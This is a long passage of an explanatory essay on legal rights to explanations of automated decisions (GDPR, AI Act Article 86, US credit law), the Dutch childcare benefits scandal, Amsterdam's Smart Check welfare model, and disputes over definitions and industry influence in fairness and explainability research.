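Companies sometimes argue that Article 22 does not cover them because another company makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely rejected this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

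### Whether this amounts to a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the dispute with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, which they first circulated in 2016. They argued that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. An adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a loan applicant could learn which inputs counted most.

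Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. A lender has to provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so this information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they interpreted it the same way. They also noted that an earlier draft had put a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the recital. On this reading, the lender could tell the applicant that it uses income, debts and postcode to predict repayment, without explaining why this applicant scored 0.89.

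Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least let that person use their other GDPR rights. An applicant can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubted the distinction between general and specific explanations. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a complete account of the model, together with the applicant's data, explains the decision. This is correct in principle, but a complete account of a random forest would be useless to most applicants.

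Much of the disagreement was about method. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi relied heavily on the wording and drafting history, while Selbst and Powles relied on the purpose of the rights.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

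CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019 a federal court found the agency had broken the GDPR. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered the information sufficient, and CK had to sue again.

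The Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the agency's explanation was true.

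The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. It relied on recital 71 and on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. Selbst and Powles had argued something similar. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

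Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not learn from either why they were refused. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation provides this information for a particular change in the data, but a feature attribution does not.

The words "actually applied" also seem to require faithfulness. A clear list of reasons produced with LIME would probably not meet the Court's standard if it did not match the lender's model, although the Court did not discuss particular methods or specify how close the match must be.

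The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. CK may therefore never see the other customers' scores that the expert wanted, but a judge could use them to check the agency's account.

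### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with a different scope. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, critical infrastructure.

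The organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender that bought its model would therefore need a contract that requires the vendor to supply enough information for these explanations.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It could cover a refusal by a loan officer who read the score, interviewed the applicant and made up their own mind. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme,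 Article 86 is also likely to have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. It adds even less after the SCHUFA ruling, which brought some decisions in which a human has the final say under the GDPR.

### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and an Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave that date for Article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but kept the general date. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

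Article 86 may still be of no use to an applicant in December 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. A lender could argue that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could answer that the article identifies the systems by naming Annex III, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to postpone it. The amending regulation does not address the point. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 2 December 2027 as the start of the obligations for Annex III systems but do not mention Article 86. An applicant would be unwise to rely on the article before then.

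Some applicants may have to wait much longer for an explanation. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though this could depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

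### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether or not a machine made the decision. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals.

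The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

The commentary lets lenders that use scorecards choose the reasons in more than one way. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for debts and 12 for time in their job. If people who just passed average 18 and 15, the shortfalls are 8 and 3, and debts are the main reason. If all applicants average 20 and 25, the shortfalls are 10 and 13, and time in the job is the main reason. Both methods are simple feature attributions, and the law allows either one, even when they give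 different main reasons for the same refusal.

Some states have gone further. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that leads to a significant decision and learn the reason for that result. Where feasible, the organisation must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future. This comes close to a legal right to a counterfactual explanation. If the data were wrong, the person can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. But the law exempts banks and much financial data, so it will help people who are refused housing more often than those who are refused loans.

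### One refusal under each rule

Suppose the applicant who scored 0.89 has debts of £5,000. The lender's records list £9,000, because they still include a loan that the applicant has repaid. With the correct figure, the score would have reached the 0.9 threshold. The model also gives lower scores to people in the applicant's postcode.

| Source of the explanation | What the applicant might learn |
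|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of their data, including the £9,000, and a plain account of how the lender used their debts, income and postcode |
| AI Act, Article 86 (once it applies) | How much the loan officer relied on the score, and that debts were a main element of the decision |
| US credit law | "Level of debts" and "area of residence" |
| Counterfactual explanation | The lender would have approved the loan if debts had been £4,000 lower |
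| Feature attribution | Debts −0.03, postcode −0.02 and income +0.01, compared with an average score of 0.93 |

The GDPR is the most useful of these for correcting the error, because the applicant can see the wrong figure and has a separate right to have it corrected. The counterfactual alone could do harm, since an applicant who doesn't know about the £9,000 might spend a year paying off another £4,000. The US notice and the attribution both direct the applicant to debts, but neither gives the figure. If the figure came from a credit agency's report, however, US law requires the lender to name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry.

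To contest the decision, the applicant needs to show that the mistake mattered. Once the applicant has seen the data, the counterfactual does this best, because it shows that somebody with £5,000 of debts would have got the loan, which the attribution can't show. The applicant also needs a procedure for objecting. If the decision was solely automated, Article 22 requires a human at the lender to consider the objection. The AI Act allows a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which can act against the lender, but its role is not to reconsider the loan. Regulation B does not require the lender to reconsider its decision.

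None of the five would be enough to show discrimination by postcode. The GDPR explanation, the US notice and the attribution could all make the applicant suspicious, but the counterfactual leaves the postcode out. Confirming the suspicion requires comparing approval rates between ethnic groups, but an applicant has no general right to other people's data, and the lender may not have recorded ethnicity. The July 2026 regulation makes such tests easier by allowing organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, including ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards, but the regulation states that this permission creates no obligation to test.

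### Who has to do the work

Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy, partly because it depends on individuals who lack the time and expertise to use it. A refused applicant has to realise that a model was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it, spot any mistake and complain. People with little money or education are likely to find each step harder, and a bad model may also harm them most.

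CK's case supports this objection, because few people would persist as long as she did over a contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision in her favour and the Court of Justice's ruling. Even then she did not have her explanation, because the Court only interprets the law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute.

However, one persistent person's work can help many others. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). BEUC adds that the prospect of having to explain decisions discourages companies from using criteria they could not defend. This is plausible, but BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and offers no measurements of the effect.

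BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they think they owe no explanation. A person whose explanation suggested a breach could then complain to the authority. US lenders already have to contact everyone they refuse, so explaining decisions without a request is clearly practicable. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or inadequate testing, which is more doubtful because an account of the main elements of one refusal will rarely contain evidence of either.

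Regulators can find such problems more easily by examining many decisions at once, but they are much less likely to notice that a lender has counted a £4,000 loan that one applicant has already repaid. The applicant would recognise that mistake immediately if the lender showed them the figure it had used.

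## Economic and political effects, and disputes about power

Algorithmic systems now affect who gets credit, work, benefits and medical care, who comes under suspicion, and who can challenge the result. Researchers in both explainable AI and algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency are concerned with opaque decisions about people who cannot contest them. A borrower who spots a mistake can ask for a correction or try another lender, but people who claim state benefits have nowhere else to apply, and the office that decides their claim may also investigate them and demand money back.

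Algorithmic systems can affect people who were not the subject of any decision. Ferrara gives the example of a route recommendation system that sends pedestrians away from certain streets, so the shops there lose customers. The shopkeepers received no score or refusal that they could question or appeal.

Studies of labour conditions, market concentration and environmental effects also come mainly from FAT researchers, because XAI methods usually start from a trained model. An explanation of a credit score cannot show what the people who labelled the training data earned, how few companies can afford to build such models, or how much electricity the models use. Even FAT researchers may have neglected these subjects. When Laufer and colleagues asked which further values FAccT should address, the answers included sustainability, ownership, and the role of power and capitalism.

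### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority has paid childcare allowance since 2005. Until 2011 it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, says the law had no hardship clause letting officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet rejected it, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a benefits office that had to run like a machine.

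If officials found an error in a parent's records, they could set the allowance for the whole year at zero and reclaim all of it. A parent who received €12,000 but failed to pay €300 of their own share of the childcare costs would owe the full €12,000. Officials also very readily suspected malice or gross negligence, and parents under such suspicion could not get a personal repayment plan. They had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, €500 each in this example, and could lose their car or home if they failed.

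In 2013, the tax authority began using a risk model that learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It used several dozen indicators and selected applications for staff to check by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Applicants without it were more likely to face a check if they also matched other indicators. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and unnecessary because the tax authority could have used less intrusive data. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

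The model did not stop payments or set the size of a debt. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents. A team the tax authority set up in 2013 to catch fraud organisers had allowances stopped for all parents at a suspected childcare agency, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony about the decisions: "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision."

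A fairer model would therefore have changed who faced a check, but a parent who made a small mistake could still have had to repay a year's allowance. A list of the model's inputs would have revealed the nationality indicator without any XAI method.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to find errors. The finance ministry's plan gave it €25 million for extra checks, and it had to recover that amount every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. One ministry made the policy and another carried it out, so responsibility was divided. Several ministers testified that they had not known how officials treated parents, which is a clear example of the problem of many hands.

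Parents could appeal, but the administrative courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the responsible state secretary at first regarded their case as isolated. The parents thus had several forums in Bovens's sense, but for years none produced consequences for the tax authority.

A second inquiry, reported in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed the cabinet and parliament, the agencies that carried out the law, and the courts. It concluded that the state had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. Its recommendations included safeguards for the use of data, but most were about institutions. For example, it called for a right to personal contact with officials, easier access to legal aid, and the abolition of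 the benefits system itself. The committee warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns were still in place.

The tax authority's surveillance went beyond childcare. It also kept a general blacklist of possible fraudsters, which had no legal basis and was often wrong, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. It was fined €3.7 million for this.

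### How many people the scandal harmed

*Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019, and that more than 1,600 children of affected parents were taken from their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. By the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward as victims (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

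The government has compensated 44,000 people, but the number of victims is in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. The government had treated parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their allowance without first sending a letter, because they then had no chance to respond. Government auditors have since confirmed records showing that many of these parents did get a letter. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, the government paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify.

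Other families are still waiting. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government had nearly finished the individual assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents can also claim for further losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. The state may also owe more to the children of affected parents. In December 2026, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about a new ruling that holds the state liable for harm to one such parent's children.

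### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for welfare benefits. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data, so they could check many of the city's claims.

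A caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found real errors. Staff would still decide on each application.

The city chose an interpretable model, an "explainable boosting machine". The model is additive, so staff could see how much each of its 15 inputs added to an applicant's score. The inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

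The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
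| Wrongly flagged, among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation. Among people whose applications were in order, the ratio was 1.7. The city's measure gives a smaller gap because it also counts people whose applications deserved investigation, and the percentages imply that they made up more of the non-Dutch group (about 60%) than of the Dutch group (about 47%). An innocent applicant would have had good reason to prefer the measure in the third row. By the measure in the last row, the model was harder on Dutch applicants.

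The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which applicants with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors and more weight to cases in which such applicants had made none. They did the reverse for Western nationalities. In the next test, the shares of wrongly flagged people in the two groups were almost equal. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

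### The residents' council and the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. After the city presented its plan in the autumn of 2021, the council's criticism led it to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022, the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The council considered an algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

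In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

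Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model had therefore learned from cases that were unusually likely to deserve investigation, and its threshold was too low. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

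Some of the reversal could be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher, but luck could fairly easily produce a gap of 18 people. If the model wrongly flagged three times as many of each, the women's rate would still be about 22% higher, but luck would be an unlikely explanation. The percentage alone does not show which case is closer to what happened in the pilot.

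Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The people who worked on Smart Check disagree about whether this was the right decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased in its own tests. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had supported the project, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

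Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process also discriminatory. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued that correcting the bias for one group would not protect narrower ones, such as migrant women. He also objected in principle to using data about past behaviour to judge what people will do.

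Both communities' tools partly worked. The readable model let the journalists invent an applicant and see how each input changed the score, and the fairness tests found bias before it could affect anybody. But the tests before the pilot did not predict how the model would behave in use, and reading the model did not reveal the bias. The journalists needed outcomes for each group to confirm the bias.

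Disclosure worked less well after the project ended. In its national Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff. The page, last changed in September 2025, does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

### Whether to build the system at all

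Some critics think that trying to make models fair distracts from whether an organisation should have the system at all. Respondents told Laufer and colleagues that FAccT papers tend to improve technologies incrementally without addressing where they are appropriate, and that organisations can use a narrow definition of fairness to excuse what they already do. This is close to the solutionism trap, but it is also a complaint about power, because an agency that asks researchers to reduce a model's bias has usually already decided whom it wants to investigate.

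De Zwart asks why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a system could use much of the same data and similar methods, but a mistake would mean little more for a resident than an unnecessary letter. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, brought up the project's cost and recalls discussing whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. The critics also ask who benefits from such projects. Vendors and consultants usually earn more if a project goes ahead, and a welfare office saves money if it finds more errors. An applicant with a correct application benefits only if the new system leads to fewer investigations of innocent people than the old one.

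The Participation Council's argument about the 3% fraud rate is a good reason to demand evidence before building anything. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. If the office investigated 70, roughly as many as the caseworkers flagged, at least 40 of the applicants investigated would not have committed fraud, even if the screening caught every case. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest errors, some of which would have left people in debt if missed. The same arithmetic applies to screening by people, so it supports cutting back investigations as much as it supports limiting the use of algorithms.

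Dutch organisations disagree about whether public bodies should use algorithms to profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that audits systems for ministries, would allow it only under strict conditions and without protected attributes such as gender. Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for decisions about welfare recipients at all. A right to appeal would probably not satisfy the recipients. In a survey of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

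Researchers who measure bias can reply that the people affected need evidence. In Rotterdam, journalists found in 2023 that a welfare fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and the city eventually suspended it. Amsterdam continued its project after the Participation Council correctly warned of the risk in a letter, and stopped it 20 months later because of the pilot's figures. The council could fairly answer that the city acted on the figures because it had never given residents a vote.

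The Amsterdam figures also had an effect because the city had promised to stop if the model was unfair. The tax authority had made no such promise and answered to almost nobody until the Ombudsman, journalists and parliament intervened. Measurement is most useful when somebody has agreed in advance which result would end the project. Amsterdam could have gone further by first asking the Participation Council whether any version of the system would be acceptable, and then agreeing those limits with it.

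### Company influence on FAccT

Some of these questions about power also apply to the researchers. Technology companies helped fund the first FAT\* conference, and employees of such companies have held organising roles. Several respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues found this troubling. One wanted the conference to be more careful about giving key positions to researchers from large technology companies. Another wrote that companies can adopt parts of the research in ways that barely help the people affected and give harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy". A third said that some questions are hard to ask inside a company.

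Companies could influence research in several ways. A company might fund research on correcting bias in its products but not on whether it should sell them. Its employees might avoid subjects that would embarrass it, without anyone telling them to. Academics might do the same if they hoped for a grant or a job from the company. None of this requires a false result, so peer reviewers would be unlikely to notice the influence.

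The survey shows that some members were worried about companies' influence, but it does not measure how far companies had changed the research. Only 42 people answered the questions about criticisms and remedies. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know who paid for each paper and compare the subjects and conclusions of company-funded work with those of other work. One respondent proposed stricter funding disclosures for submissions, which would make this comparison possible, and limits on company researchers among the organisers. Others hoped the conference would find a way for companies to contribute, since they employ many good researchers. Company researchers may also have access to systems and data that outsiders cannot get.

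Laufer and colleagues passed on their respondents' recommendation that FAccT be more transparent about its relationship with industry. Dudy and colleagues later gave members a more formal way to raise such concerns, combining a workshop at the conference with the online poll and a report to FAccT's leadership about how to run the conference. Participants could add their own statements for others to vote on, so the organisers did not control the whole agenda. But like Amsterdam's Participation Council, the participants could advise the people in charge but not overrule them.

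### The field's own politics

FAccT's members also seem to have similar political views. Of the 54 people who described their politics to Laufer and colleagues, 67% chose "liberal" and the rest wrote their own answers, most often "socialist". The five researchers who ran the survey also describe themselves as liberal or left-wing.

They looked for signs of this in the papers by counting words that psychologists associate with different moral concerns. Words about fairness and unfairness made up 53.5% of the matches, and words about care and harm another 16.7%. Earlier research has linked emphasis on these two concerns to liberal cultures. But papers at a conference on fairness would contain the word "fair" whatever their authors' politics, so the count adds little to the survey. The researchers also found many matches for loyalty and respect for authority, but noticed that these came largely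 from words such as "group" and "protected", which have other meanings in this field.

Members complain about different kinds of narrowness. One respondent objected to research done through an ideological prism, and another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Others thought the conference too technical, too American, or too willing to accept small improvements. One described a division between people who count gradual change as progress and people who count only revolutionary change.

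Shared politics can affect which errors researchers look for. Amsterdam's measure counted people whom the city investigated needlessly, but not incorrect claims that it missed. That choice was defensible because a needless investigation can seriously harm a poor family. A researcher more worried about public spending might have wanted missed claims counted too, and might also have asked earlier whether the compensation scheme for the childcare scandal was paying the wrong people. But Dutch politicians and journalists had focused heavily on fraud for years, and the 2024 inquiry found that this had helped produce the policies that ruined innocent parents.

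## How missing definitions have slowed the research

When Amsterdam's officials and the Participation Council argued about whether Smart Check was fair, the officials were thinking of its error rates, while the council was thinking of whether an algorithm should screen applicants at all. Researchers misunderstand each other in similar ways, because they often call a system "fair", "biased" or "interpretable" without saying what they mean. There is good evidence that definitions are missing, but much weaker evidence that this has slowed the research.

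### Words without an agreed meaning

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton concluded from the literature that the word was ill-defined, rather than having an agreed definition that nobody had written down, and that the claims therefore only sounded scientific. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, clues about causes, and checks for discrimination. They also had different ideas of what it means to understand how a model works. It could mean that a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has a plain meaning, or that researchers understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution.

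Which of two models is more interpretable can depend on what "interpretable" means. Researchers often apply the word to linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, more readily than to neural networks. The clearest advantage of linear models is that researchers understand how they are trained. However, a patient person might be able to work through a very small network but not a linear model with 5,000 inputs. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and these inputs may have no plain meaning.

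The confusion over terms has lasted. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who study or use explanations of language-processing systems. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, and the others distinguished them. Definitions varied more among the academics than among the people in industry, so the academics may be causing some of the confusion.

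"Fairness" has a different problem, because several disciplines have worked out detailed meanings for it. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes how these meanings differ. A US lawyer might ask whether our lender treated applicants differently because of a protected attribute, or used a neutral rule that hurt one group more without a good business reason. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness depends on duties, on consequences, or on the rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society. A social scientist might ask how one group came to have less money and worse credit records, and whether the lender's rule prolongs that disadvantage. Many computer scientists would compare a statistic between groups, while others call a network "fair" if it shares its capacity equally among users.

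Mulligan and colleagues drew on their own fields and the literature they knew, and did not count how often each meaning occurs. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) later provided some counts in *Fairness Across Fields*, which compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in a system's results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. The human science articles emphasised history, structural inequality and power. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to compare the metrics each side used, but found that the question did not apply to the human sciences. Their selection rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the rules favoured human science articles about the social effects of algorithms or the failings of engineers' methods.

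Research on language systems has a similar problem with the term "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on the subject and found that their reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and that their measures matched those reasons poorly. For example, a paper might begin with the harm a hiring tool does to women, then measure only how closely a model associates "nurse" with "she". Even a large improvement on that measure might not help any applicants. Blodgett et al. want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also recommend studying how language relates to social hierarchies, and starting from the experience of the people a system affects.

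### Policy documents and research papers

Governments and AI researchers use many of the same terms, but at different rates. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with the titles and abstracts of more than 322,000 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. All except privacy and security were among the five rarest terms in the research. In 2021, only 276 papers mentioned accountability, while 14,812 mentioned reliability.

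Part of this gap comes from how researchers ordinarily use these words. Many abstracts say that a method produces "reliable results", and about a third of the most-cited papers on reliability used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the most-cited abstracts containing "bias" used it in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination. The count could also miss papers about audits or liability that never use the word "accountability". It covers AI research in general, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that 26% of early FAccT papers dealt with accountability. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that most AI researchers work on other topics than they are evidence that researchers and governments misunderstand each other.

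The policy documents also have gaps. Japan's guidance leaves explanations to be given "case by case", and a US order extends them to "others, as appropriate". Canada defines fairness by procedure, including the right to be heard and to receive reasons, while the other four countries connect it with discrimination. Definitions of technical terms also conflict. The US standards agency NIST uses "explainability" for an account of how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means, and Toney-Wails and colleagues report that Amazon almost reverses the two.

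They nevertheless conclude that governments and researchers broadly agree on what the main terms mean and could overcome their remaining differences. This is a useful counterweight to the more pessimistic papers, but agreement on a principle may not settle a particular case. The lender, its regulator and a consumer group could all agree that lending should be fair and still disagree about whether approval rates have to be equal.

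### What XAI papers define and test

The most detailed evidence on XAI comes from *Position*, in which Michal Moshkovitz and nine colleagues argue that the field should put foundations ahead of new methods. Rudin, one of the ten, has objected for years to explaining black boxes, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

The researchers collected papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, though their results table also includes ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models. For the 617 papers that remained, they used the language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. As a check, they repeated the process on smaller samples from CVPR, a computer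 vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

| Claimed in the paper | Three main conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

About 20% of the papers at the main conferences emphasised theory, almost twice as many as gave a formal definition. The researchers found that this theory usually concerned side issues.

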